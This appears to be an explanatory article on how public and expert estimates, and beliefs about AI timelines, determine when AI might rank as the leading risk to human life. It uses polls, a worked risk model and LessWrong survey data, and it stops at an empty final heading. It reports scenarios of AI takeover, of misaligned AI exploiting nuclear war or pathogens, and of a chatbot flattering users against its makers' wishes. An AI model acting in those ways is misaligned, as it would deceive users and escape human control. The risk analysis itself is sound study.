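# When AI might become the leading risk to human life: expert and public estimates, and how beliefs about timing shape risk rankings

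## What it means to call AI the leading risk to human life

Researchers and pollsters who ask what could kill a large share of humanity usually compare artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and asteroid impacts. Some people already rank AI first, others expect it to become the leading risk within some decades, and others think it never will. They disagree about when machines more capable than people will arrive and how dangerous such machines would be. But some of the apparent disagreement arises because they mean different things by "leading risk".

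In September 2025, the polling company YouGov gave about 1,100 American adults a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them pick up to three. According to YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), 12% picked robots or artificial intelligence, while 51% picked nuclear war. Six months later, 45% of a similar sample said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race, according to YouGov's *AI* (2026).

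The fourfold difference between the September poll and the one the following spring comes from the questions asked rather than a change in opinion. YouGov had already found 46% concerned in April 2023. The September respondents ranked threats against each other, while the spring respondents judged AI alone. Someone who fears nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and AI, in that order, would run out of picks before reaching AI but could still honestly report being concerned about it. Neither group gave a probability of extinction from AI, or a date.

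### Four readings of "leading risk"

A person who calls AI the leading risk may mean that it carries the most expected deaths this year. Expected deaths are calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible event by the deaths it would cause, then adding the results. Infectious disease normally ranks first by this measure because it kills many people every year, even without a new pandemic. Tuberculosis alone kills about 1.2 million people a year. But AI can overtake infectious disease even if the probability of an AI catastrophe is small. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 7,000 chance that AI kills everyone within the year amounts to roughly as many expected deaths as tuberculosis causes.

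Or the person may mean the highest chance of a global catastrophe by some date. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Surveys define that share very differently, for instance as 10% of all people within five years or 90% before 2100. At the 10% threshold, nuclear war and pandemics are strong rivals to AI, since either could conceivably kill 800 million people without any new invention. Some climate modellers think a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, though their estimate is still below 90% of humanity. Others expect much less smoke and a milder famine.

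The ranking can change again when risks are compared by their chance of causing extinction by a given date. Extinction means the death of all humans, or of so many that a survey counts it as the same (one major forecasting tournament uses fewer than 5,000 survivors). Nuclear war and natural pandemics tend to rank lower on this measure because both would probably leave survivors somewhere. AI tends to rank higher because a capable machine with a reason to kill the survivors could search for them, though such a machine may never exist. The date also matters a lot. A 2030 deadline favours weapons that already exist, because AI would have seventy fewer years to develop than under a 2100 deadline.

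On the fourth reading, the leading risk is the one with the highest hazard in a given year, where hazard is the probability that an event happens that year if it has not happened before. A forecaster can hold, without contradiction, that nuclear war has the highest hazard in 2027 because the missiles are already deployed, that an engineered pandemic overtakes it in the 2030s, and that AI leads from 2045. The crossover date is the first year in which AI's estimated risk exceeds that of every other threat, by whichever measure one has chosen.

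Many of the expert estimates also use a wider category than extinction, called existential catastrophe. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserves the name "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. Such an outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify, because humanity could recover from it, but a world in which people survived and were fed while machines permanently held all the power would. Someone who thinks AI is more likely to sideline people than to kill them will therefore rank it much higher among existential risks than among extinction risks.

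### Unfriendly AI and AI in human hands

Unfriendly AI is an AI more capable than humans whose goals conflict with human survival or wellbeing. The term dates from around 2000 and suggests malice, though the argument does not depend on it. In Bostrom's early version, under the heading "badly programmed superintelligence", the builders make a mistake. They tell a vastly intelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom placed this fourth in a rough ranking of sudden ways humanity could go extinct, below nuclear war and just above an engineered virus, and offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

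Researchers now usually say "misaligned AI" instead of "unfriendly AI". An unfriendly AI is misaligned by definition, but researchers also apply the newer term to existing systems that pursue something other than what their makers intended and could not threaten the species, such as a chatbot that flatters its users against its makers' wishes.

People can also do great harm with an AI that has no troublesome goals. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), a Lancet study listed "malicious use" of AI alongside nuclear war as an extinction threat this century, though an unlikely one. Because misuse, unlike unfriendly AI as defined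 above, does not require a machine more capable than people, someone who expects such machines only in 2080 can still rank AI high today.

The two kinds of harm are much harder to separate in a ranking than in a definition. Suppose a small group uses an AI model to design a virus that kills a tenth of humanity. This is a pandemic by cause of death and terrorism by motive. Whether it is also an AI catastrophe seems to depend on whether the group would have succeeded without the model, which would be hard to establish afterwards and is even harder to predict. If a survey lists "pandemic" and "AI" separately, each respondent has to decide where such deaths belong. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every scenario and its probability but rank the risks differently, and anyone who adds up the categories may count the same deaths twice.

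Deaths caused by an unfriendly AI would also be hard to classify. A member of a team at RAND, a policy research organisation, described in Scientific American how the team studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside its motives. The team examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and found that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. Risk rankings usually list these three threats separately, so a ranking that classified deaths strictly by their immediate cause would attribute none of the deaths in these scenarios to AI.

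Bostrom noted that accident and intent are also hard to separate. Nuclear technology used only for power stations could not destroy the planet, but states also build weapons, race each other and keep missiles on alert, so an accident can start a war. An AI warning system that misread radar data during such a standoff would be an example of AI risk, nuclear risk and human folly at once.

### How surveys put the question

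Asking people to pick the single most likely threat is the simplest format, but it loses the most information. A threat that everybody puts second scores zero. The results also depend on how the list divides up threats. YouGov's 2023 list had separate entries for nuclear weapons and world war, so a pick-one question would split the votes of people who fear a nuclear world war. Letting people pick up to three threats reduces both problems. In both formats, the percentages show how many people chose a threat, not how likely they think it is. For example, 51% of Americans chose nuclear war, but a respondent may choose three threats while thinking all of them unlikely.

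A list also reminds people of threats they would not have thought of, so some researchers ask respondents to name threats unprompted. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults for the three factors most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated that 9% would mention AI, against 58% for climate change. The answers measure what comes to mind, which is not quite the same as what people believe when they think about it. Researchers also have to decide which answers count as AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of AI as a threat, counts "robots" and "computers" but not "technology". It asks for three events in order of probability, but treats people as equally aware whether they put AI first or third.

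Asking people for a probability comes closest to what the four readings require, provided the question specifies the outcome and the date. People's answers express what they believe. Before the first atomic test, to use Bostrom's example, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could yet be sure, so in Bostrom's sense the risk was real at the time. However, forecasters get little correction, and Bostrom notes that betting on human extinction would be foolish because the winner could never collect.

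Respondents to other surveys estimate a year, nearly always the year when AI of some stated ability will arrive. Their answers give a timeline, which is a person's probability distribution over possible dates or, more often, a single point on it. Turning a timeline into a risk estimate also requires a conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that advanced AI arrives. People who agree on the year can differ widely on that probability.

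The last common format, a level of concern, is the hardest to interpret. "Very concerned" may mean that the respondent thinks the event is likely, that it would be dreadful if it happened, or both. When YouGov asked the same Americans in 2023 about nine possible causes of extinction, AI ranked fifth by concern but just above the bottom two by likelihood, while an act of God ranked sixth by concern and third by likelihood. Small changes in the stated outcome also matter. Quinnipiac found 73% concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is a much weaker claim than that AI will end the human race. People who think AI is likely to cause extinction also don't necessarily treat it as a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity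 would go extinct because of AI, but 6% named AI among their two most important issues.

### Medians, quartiles and two sources of error

Researchers usually report probabilities and years as a median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. If seven people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 30 and 90%, the median is 5%. The average is almost 20%, because the single answer of 90% raises it. Quartiles mark the points a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted answers, here 1% and 30%, and about half the answers lie between them. When opinions are this scattered, the quartiles are often more informative than the median.

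"Median" can also describe one person's forecast. A person's median year for advanced AI is the year by which they think it is as likely as not to have arrived. A survey's headline date is often the median of these personal medians, and it may not show how unsure each respondent is or how much respondents differ from one another.

Also, the threat with the highest median estimate may not be the one most forecasters rank highest. If one forecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% and from nuclear war at 6%, a second puts them at 10% and 11%, and a third at 50% and 2%, the median is 10% for AI and 6% for nuclear war. Yet two of the three forecasters rank nuclear war higher. The reverse can also happen, with most forecasters ranking AI highest while another threat has a higher median.

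A selection effect arises when the people who answer a poll differ from the population it is meant to describe in ways that affect their answers. YouGov draws on a panel of volunteers and corrects for this by giving more weight to members of under-represented groups; in the spring 2026 poll, the weights ran from about 0.05 to about 5. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those 65 and older, so weighting by age keeps a surplus of young volunteers from inflating the total. Frequent users of AI tools were also more concerned than people who never use them (63% against 37%), but YouGov did not weight by AI use, so the weights do not directly correct for that difference. Selection effects are harder to correct in expert surveys, since people often go into research on AI risk because they already think the risk is high.

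A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording, order or setting. Such effects are easy to suspect but don't always occur. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from August, opened with a question that let respondents pick up to three answers. In the September poll, the same question came after ten others about God, the Bible and the end of the world. Nuclear war was picked by 55% in August and 51% in September, climate change by 34% and 35%, and pandemics by 26% both times. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

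Naming a specific cause seems to raise people's concern about extinction. Early in its April 2023 poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later it asked the same people about particular causes, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction by nuclear weapons is one way for the human race to end. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of finding a specific story more likely than the general event that contains it. A poll that names only AI will probably inflate concern somewhat for the same reason.

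## How a belief about timing becomes a ranking of risks

To find the crossover date, when AI would become the leading risk to human life, a person has to combine a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive with an estimate of the risk to life it would then pose, and compare the result with the largest other threat. On fairly ordinary assumptions, even someone whose median date for advanced AI is fifty years away may have to rank it first in about twenty years.

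### The model

The model relies on the distinction between state risks and step risks that Bostrom drew in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from staying in a situation, so it grows with time. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 (EA Forum, *State vs. step risk*). A step risk comes from a change, such as the creation of the first machine more capable than people. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) treats AI as a step risk. The danger rises sharply when such a machine appears and then probably stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or a machine with good aims protects people from other dangers.

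The simplest model treats AI as a step risk with an unknown date, and the largest rival as a state risk with a constant yearly hazard, r. The conditional risk is q. By yearly hazard, AI leads once

hazard of arrival in year t × q > r.

By cumulative risk, AI leads once

chance of arrival by year t × q > r × t.

Finding out which threat will be most dangerous in 2050 requires comparing yearly risks, but a survey question about which threat is most likely to have caused a catastrophe by 2050 is about cumulative risk.

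Multiplying r by t gives a slightly inexact probability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, gives the exact conversion. At a hazard of 1% a month, twelve months add up to 0.12, so the chance of a catastrophe that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. For small hazards the difference hardly matters. For example, a 1 in 30 risk per century is 0.0333% a year by division and 0.0339% by the exact formula.

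The other simplifications are more serious. In the model, AI can cause harm only at the moment it arrives. The conditional risk is the same whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2090. The rival hazard never changes, AI has no effect on it, and no other disaster delays AI.

### A worked example with a fifty-year median

The following numbers are illustrative and are not anyone's forecast. Let r be 0.0333% a year, which spreads evenly over a century the 1 in 30 risk of existential catastrophe that the philosopher Toby Ord assigned to engineered pandemics. Let q be 5%. For the timeline, take a logistic distribution, an S-shaped curve, with a median of 50 years and a scale of 12 years. The scale sets how spread out the dates are. The chance that AI has arrived by year t is then

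F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 50)/12)),

which puts about 80% of the probability between years 25 and 77.

For a logistic curve, the hazard of arrival in year t is F(t) divided by the scale, here 12. AI therefore becomes the leading risk by yearly hazard once F(t)/12 × 0.05 exceeds 0.000333, which happens when F(t) passes 0.08. That occurs at t = 50 + 12 × ln(0.08/0.92) = 50 − 29.3, or about 21 years.

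The cumulative version needs a small correction because the curve gives a 1.5% chance that AI arrived before today, which it did not. The correction removes that 1.5% and rescales the rest to 100%. Yearly hazard needs no correction because it already assumes that AI has not arrived. The corrected chance of arrival by year 37 is 24.1%, which makes the AI risk 1.21%, compared with 1.23% for the rival. By year 38 the chance is 25.8%, and the AI risk is larger, at 1.29% compared with 1.27%.

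So with a fifty-year median, the yearly crossover comes well before the fifty years are up, when there is only about a 7% chance that AI will have arrived. The table gives the same calculation for other beliefs, with r unchanged.

| Median arrival (years) | Scale (years) | Conditional risk | Leads by yearly hazard after | Leads by cumulative risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 5% | 21 years | 38 years |
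| 50 | 5 | 5% | 33 years | 46 years |
| 50 | 20 | 5% | 13 years | 28 years |
| 8 | 3 | 5% | already leads | already leads |
| 50 | 12 | 0.5% | 67 years | never |
| 50 | 12 | 0.1% | never | never |

With a median of 8 years and a scale of 3, the hazard of arrival is already about 2.2% a year. Multiplying that by 5% gives 0.11% a year, more than three times the rival hazard.

Lowering the conditional risk, q, delays or prevents AI from overtaking the rival risk. At q = 0.5%, F(t) has to reach 0.8 instead of 0.08, which takes 50 + 12 × ln(4), or about 67 years. At q = 0.1%, it would have to reach 4, which is impossible for a probability. The arrival hazard on this curve never exceeds 1/12, or 8.3% a year, so at q = 0.1% AI's hazard never exceeds 0.008% a year, a quarter of the rival's. AI overtakes the rival only if q is above 0.4%.

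The 67-year figure applies only if AI still hasn't arrived by then, and this person thinks there is about an 80% chance that it will have. Seen from today, the chance of an AI catastrophe in any single calendar year peaks at about 0.011%, so in this case AI is not the likelier cause of death in any future year and never leads by cumulative risk. At q = 5%, the estimate that assumes AI hasn't arrived and the estimate seen from today nearly agree on when AI takes the lead. Seen from today, AI is the likelier cause of death in each year from about year 22 to year 78. It then falls behind because it will probably have arrived already, with or without a catastrophe.

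### Early tails and conditional risk

The first three rows of the table share a median, but their crossovers are twenty years apart. (Removing the chance that AI has already arrived raises the median, by about three years in the widest case.) A wider curve puts more probability on the next two decades, and the yearly crossover depends on that early probability. Someone who says "about fifty years, but I really have no idea" should therefore rank AI as the leading risk at an earlier date than someone who says "fifty years, give or take ten".

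Real timelines tend to be wide and lopsided. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that forecasters should spread their estimates over many years, with a long tail of late dates. Ord's own median is about twelve years away, but he gives roughly a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world within five. With the illustrative 5% conditional risk, that chance alone implies a 1% risk of catastrophe within five years, compared with 0.17% for the rival risk. Ord also suggests that many disputes about timelines come from people describing different parts of a similar distribution. One person may stress that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and another that it will probably take ten or twenty. Both can be right, but only the first claim has much bearing on whether AI is the leading risk now.

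Conditional risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI is built, can matter as much as timing, or far more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, half of them concerned and half sceptical, for eight weeks of reading and argument. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median concerned participant ended at a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic at 0.12%. But the groups barely differed on whether powerful AI, defined as AI better than humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would exist by then. The median was 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. Dividing each group's median for catastrophe by its median for powerful AI is crude, but it implies a conditional risk of about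 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Almost all of that gap must come from what people expect after powerful AI arrives, including how long any harm would take, rather than from when it arrives.

People can also agree on AI's rank for opposite reasons. Suppose one person has the eight-year timeline from the table and thinks advanced AI would be fairly safe, with a conditional risk of 2%. Another has the fifty-year timeline and a conditional risk of 34%. Both put AI's present hazard at 0.043% a year, just above the rival, so they would rank it the same today. If progress stalled and advanced AI seemed at least fifty years away, the first person would rank AI much lower, while the second would barely change its ranking. A convincing demonstration that such systems can be made safe would matter much more to the second person.

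### How a cut-off date changes the ranking

Many surveys ask about catastrophe by 2100, which is 74 years away. Suppose a second person thinks AI is four times as dangerous as the person in the main example does, but much further off, with a conditional risk of 20%, a median of 150 years and a scale of 36. By 2100, the first person puts the risk at 4.4% from AI and 2.5% from the rival. The second puts them at 1.9% and 2.5%, and so ranks AI below the rival despite considering AI more dangerous than the first person does. If the question ran to 2200, the second person's figures would be 13% for AI and 5.8% for the rival.

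Different beliefs about timing may explain part of the disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues studied. When they asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms (major population decline, very low wellbeing or extinction), the two groups' medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics had spread their probability over the centuries, while the concerned group had put most of theirs before 2100. Because the question changed both the time period and the outcomes, the result does not show how much of the convergence came from the longer period alone.

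A longer horizon does not always move AI up the ranking. In the main example, AI's cumulative risk never exceeds 5%, while the rival's keeps growing and is the larger of the two again after 150 years. This is partly an artefact of holding r constant for so long, but the point applies to anyone who thinks AI will be dangerous for a single period and other threats are permanent.

Short time windows can also change the ranking. Replying to Eevee's *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?* (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter weeatquince named nuclear war as the leading risk for the next one to three years, AI for years 4 to 20, either AI or man-made pandemics for years 21 to 50, and unknown risks after that. In this view, AI loses its clear lead because a later arrival leaves more time to make it safe. The simple model does not account for that extra time.

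Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* converts several estimates of AI risk into yearly rates but leaves out AI researchers' widely quoted 10%, because the survey behind it sets no time frame. No one can compare such an estimate with the yearly risk of nuclear war without first adding a timeline.

### When the rival hazard changes

Of all the inputs, the rival hazard may be the least settled. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that setting priorities may require only the order of the risks, which is less demanding than knowing their size. But the order is also fragile when a rival's range is wide enough. They cite a 90% confidence interval for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia that runs from 0.001% to 7% a year. At the bottom of that range, AI in the main example leads already.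 At the top it never leads, because its hazard cannot rise above 0.42% a year. (Such a war would be a global catastrophe by many definitions but probably not an existential one, so the comparison only works at a lower bar.)

The record does rule out some of the highest values. If the risk were 7% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war from the first Soviet bomb in 1949 until today would have been about 1 in 270. Rohin Shah argued more generally in the same forum discussion that nuclear war's risk has a rough ceiling because it has not destroyed humanity, and that this argument can't be made for a technology that does not exist yet.

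Doubling r moves the yearly crossover in the main example from year 21 to year 30, and AI then never leads by cumulative risk. Halving it moves the crossover to year 12. The choice of rival can matter even more. McAleese, using Ord's estimates, puts the total state risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at only about 0.003% a year. Compared with that total, AI leads from the start, even with a fifty-year median.

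McAleese classes engineered pandemics as a step risk, so spreading their 1 in 30 evenly over the century is questionable. If the dangerous biology becomes widely available only in the 2060s, the pandemic risk is lower until then, so AI becomes the leading risk earlier and may lose that position later. Other risks also change over time. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since his 2020 book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects the background risk to keep rising as powerful technologies other than AI appear, which would delay the crossover. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe two forces that lower risk: new technology can supply defences, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety.

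AI is one of those new technologies, and it raises the pandemic hazard if it helps people make biological weapons before it becomes dangerous in its own right. A survey that counts those deaths under pandemics will then show a later crossover than one that counts them under AI. An aligned AI more capable than people might instead remove most of the rival risk once it arrived. This would not change the yearly crossover, which concerns the time before arrival. It would stop the rival's cumulative risk from growing in the worlds where AI has already arrived, but in the main example this only moves the cumulative crossover from year 38 to year 36.

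Another catastrophe could also come first, but at the illustrative rate the chance of this within fifty years is under 2%, so it barely affects the result. A war that civilisation survives matters more to the model, because it might wreck chip factories and delay AI. If the whole timeline slips by a year, the yearly crossover comes a year later. But McAleese notes that war can also damage the cooperation needed to develop AI safely, which would raise the conditional risk and make the crossover earlier.

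### When conditional risk depends on the date

Holding q constant is probably the least realistic of these assumptions, because an early arrival would leave less time to prepare. If q instead falls in a straight line from 15% for an AI that arrives today to 5% for one that arrives in year 50, the yearly crossover on the fifty-year timeline comes after about 8 years instead of 21.

McAleese makes a much stronger assumption. He guesses that a superhuman AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He calls both numbers very uncertain. If the same decline starts today, AI is immediately the leading risk, at 0.064% a year, even with the fifty-year median. It stays the leading risk until about year 49 and never leads again, because by then researchers have nearly solved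 the safety problem.

Preparation may depend less on the calendar date than on how quickly AI improves in the final stage. In an example from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. Rules that hold companies below a set level of risk could lower that chance to about 40%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds an economic model around the same two percentages, but in it a twelve-month pause lowers the risk to 40%. If the competing laboratories in the model coordinate and stretch the final stage to 69 months, the risk falls to 6%.

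In the fifty-year example, 75% or 40% would make AI the leading risk today, while at 6% it would not lead for about 18 years. So a disagreement over the last few years of development could matter more than decades of disagreement over when those years begin. But the models are not independent evidence that the risk is near 75%, because the AI Futures Project offered that number only as an example and Gan's model uses it too. Gan also stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and the slope of any declining q depends on that amount.

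A later arrival could also be more dangerous. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which computers become very cheap and powerful before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Many small groups could then build one, including some with no safety staff. If q rises with time for this reason, early arrivals are safer than average and the crossover moves later. The argument that earlier arrival is worse seems stronger for the next decade, when there is little time to prepare, than for a choice between 2070 and 2090.

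### When harm comes long after arrival

Advanced AI might exist for years before it could do much harm. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord compared a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who lacks experience, and suggested that it might need six months to twenty years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. A ten-year lag between arrival and harm would delay the yearly crossover in the main example by about ten years. It would delay the cumulative crossover by more, from year 38 to year 53, because the rival's risk keeps accumulating in the meantime.

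The sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues seem to expect a far longer lag. They thought powerful AI would very probably exist by 2100, but their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. If someone expects centuries to pass between the technology and its worst effects, we can infer very little from their timeline for the technology about when they expect AI to become the leading risk.

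The harm may also have no single date. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates decisive risks, which strike suddenly, from accumulative ones, which build up gradually. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise puts gradual, permanent disempowerment on a separate probability branch from sudden catastrophe, so a model of sudden catastrophe alone omits it. Adding that branch raises the estimate of AI's total existential risk. If the gradual harm begins with systems weaker than those people have in mind when they give a timeline, the crossover also comes earlier.

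In Gan's model, the danger can continue even after AI arrives safely. Part of the hazard comes from each advance to a stronger system, and part from every month that a capable system stays in use. Including the second part leaves the date when AI first becomes the leading risk about the same, but AI may then remain the leading risk for as long as people keep running such systems.

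## Informal polls of online communities

LessWrong is an online forum about how to reason well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about unfriendly AI, started it in 2009. The blogger Scott Alexander ran most of the surveys of its readers up to 2014, and other volunteers have run them since. These surveys are useful here because the same people said both which disaster was most likely to kill most of humanity and when they expected machines to overtake people.

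The surveys were open to anyone who came across the link, so the respondents were self-selected. According to *2011 Survey Results*, 89% of the 1,090 respondents that year were men, their average age was 27 and about a third were computer scientists. Their answers don't show what the public thought, and may not show what a typical reader thought, since keen readers were probably more likely to respond. Respondents also probably worried about AI more than most people, because they chose to read a forum whose founder warns about it. It would therefore be more informative if they ranked another threat first than if they ranked AI first.

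### Which disaster would kill most of humanity

In 2011, Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 17.8%, followed by unfriendly AI with 16.5% and nuclear war with 13.9%. A natural pandemic got 8.2%.

Engineered pandemics beat AI by only 14 votes, which could easily be chance. Alexander added the two kinds of pandemic together, which increased the lead to 103 votes, and called pandemics "the overwhelming leader". Other groupings are just as defensible. Ecological collapse and economic or political collapse together got 279 votes, four fewer than all pandemics. AI and nanotechnology, two technologies that might escape human control, together got 226, more than engineered pandemics alone. Since AI's rank depends on the grouping, its share of the vote is a better guide to how opinion changed.

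In 2012, with 1,195 respondents, the share choosing engineered pandemics rose to 23% and the share choosing AI fell to 13.5%, behind environmental collapse. Alexander repeated the question in 2013 and 2014, and new organisers kept it in 2016. The published percentages are not quite comparable, because the 2016 figures leave out people who skipped the question and the earlier ones include them. The table therefore counts only people who picked one of the eight listed disasters.

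| Most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 25% | 25% | 22% | 23% |
| Natural pandemic | 9% | 9% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Unfriendly AI | 18% | 15% | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 15% | 14% | 14% | 17% | 21% |
| Environmental collapse | 15% | 16% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Economic or political collapse | 14% | 13% | 12% | 11% | 9% |
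| Asteroid | 5% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| People choosing one of these | 985 | 1,086 | 1,510 | 1,386 | 1,542 |

AI never came first, and its share stayed between 15% and 18% with no clear trend. Nuclear war's share changed more, and it overtook AI in 2016. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports a rise of 4.8 percentage points since 2014, though the rise is about 4 points on the common basis used in the table. It suggests world politics or new respondents as possible causes but does not determine which was responsible. Both explanations are plausible. The 2016 survey reached readers who had moved from LessWrong to other sites, and it drew 3,083 people, twice as many as in 2014.

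Many respondents supported work on AI safety even though they didn't consider AI the most likely threat to human life. In 2014 they gave the mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on unfriendly AI, an average rating of 3.9 out of 5, though only about one in six picked AI. Their donations differed even more from their rankings. In the 2016 analysis, 100 people reported giving MIRI a total of about $142,000 in the past year. Six people reported giving a total of $491 to charities that work against nuclear war, although more respondents had picked nuclear war than AI.

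One commenter on the 2011 results explained how a person could hold both views. The question was which disaster was most likely, and someone could think unfriendly AI was half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times worse. Another commenter thought a friendly AI, one that shared human goals, might be the best protection against all the other dangers.

The published results for 2022 and 2023 do not include answers to the disaster question. This is unfortunate because respondents' expectations about AI changed far more after 2016 than while organisers were still asking that question.

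### When respondents expected the singularity

Survey respondents also estimated the year of the singularity, roughly the point at which machines surpass people and begin to transform the world faster than people can follow. They separately estimated the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people. The last column below shows 100% minus the median answer.

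| Survey | Respondents | Median year of singularity | Years away | Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | 58 | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 69 | 20% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | not reported | – | 20% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 2089 | 76 | 20% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 | 76 | 20% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 2080 | 64 | 20% |
| 2022 | 186 | 2043 | 21 | 30% |
| 2023 | 558 | 2040 | 17 | 35% |

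Answers varied widely around the medians. In 2011, a quarter of the answers were 2050 or earlier and another quarter were 2150 or later. A few people gave very distant years, which made the averages useless. In 2009, one answer of 100,000 AD raised the average to 9,899.

Respondents also differed over what the question meant. In 2016, they had to assume that a singularity would happen at some point and name the year it was equally likely to come before or after. They could leave the answer blank if they thought a singularity too unlikely to consider. The 2011 wording was less clear, and one respondent answered 2350 despite thinking that a singularity would probably never happen. The medians therefore describe when respondents expected a singularity, assuming one would happen, and make the group look more confident than it was that one would.

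Some readers suspected that the disaster question, which mentioned 2100, had drawn people's guesses towards that year. Alexander changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and found no significant difference between the earlier and later answers. This is only weak evidence against their suspicion, because the test he used compares averages, and extreme answers could have hidden a real effect unless he removed them first.

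### Does the 2100 deadline explain AI's second place?

In the discussion of the 2011 results, one respondent pointed out that someone who saw little chance of superhuman AI before 2100 would not pick AI, however dangerous they thought it would be. Another said that an engineered pandemic might be possible soon, while unfriendly AI still depended on a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. Both arguments are logically sound, and the 2100 deadline probably reduced the number of votes for AI, since a quarter of the 2011 dates were 2150 or later.

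But it can't explain most of the result. In 2013, 1,195 people gave a year for the singularity, and about 600 of them gave 2090 or earlier. Only 233 respondents picked AI as the most likely disaster, so at least 360 people gave a date before 2100 but did not pick AI. Some may have doubted that a singularity would happen at all. Others must have expected it to go fairly well (a low conditional risk in the earlier model) or thought the alternatives more dangerous (a high rival hazard).

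### The change after 2016

Between 2016 and 2022, the median date moved from 2080 to 2043. The organiser of the 2023 survey found this shift less strange on reflection, because there had been much less investment in AI and fewer public advances in the five years before 2016 than in the five years before 2023.

A change in who answered could also have made the median earlier. *2022 Survey Results* covers only 186 people. The organiser blamed the low turnout mainly on the lapse of the annual tradition, and had deliberately not advertised the survey outside LessWrong. About 18% of respondents worked in AI, compared with 4% in 2011, and a larger share than before had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's essays.

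These differences probably account for only a small part of the shift. Of the 132 people in the 2022 survey who gave a usable year, about 99 gave 2060 or earlier. Even if all 32 of the AI workers were among those 99, about two thirds of the other respondents gave 2060 or earlier, compared with only about a quarter of all answers in 2014. The dates in the larger 2023 survey were much the same as those in the 2022 survey.

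In 2023 the organiser added a question about when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that human experts currently do. The median answer was 2030, ten years before the median for the singularity. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous once it matches experts should therefore use a much earlier date than the singularity median to estimate when it becomes the leading risk.

The median chance of catastrophe rose as the dates moved closer, from 20% in 2016 to 35% in 2023. The rise is consistent with growing worry about AI, but respondents did not say which catastrophe they had in mind. Confusion may also explain part of the rise. The heading above the question referred to catastrophic risk, but the question asked for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so some people may have given the chance of one happening instead.

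### Where the figure of fifty years comes from

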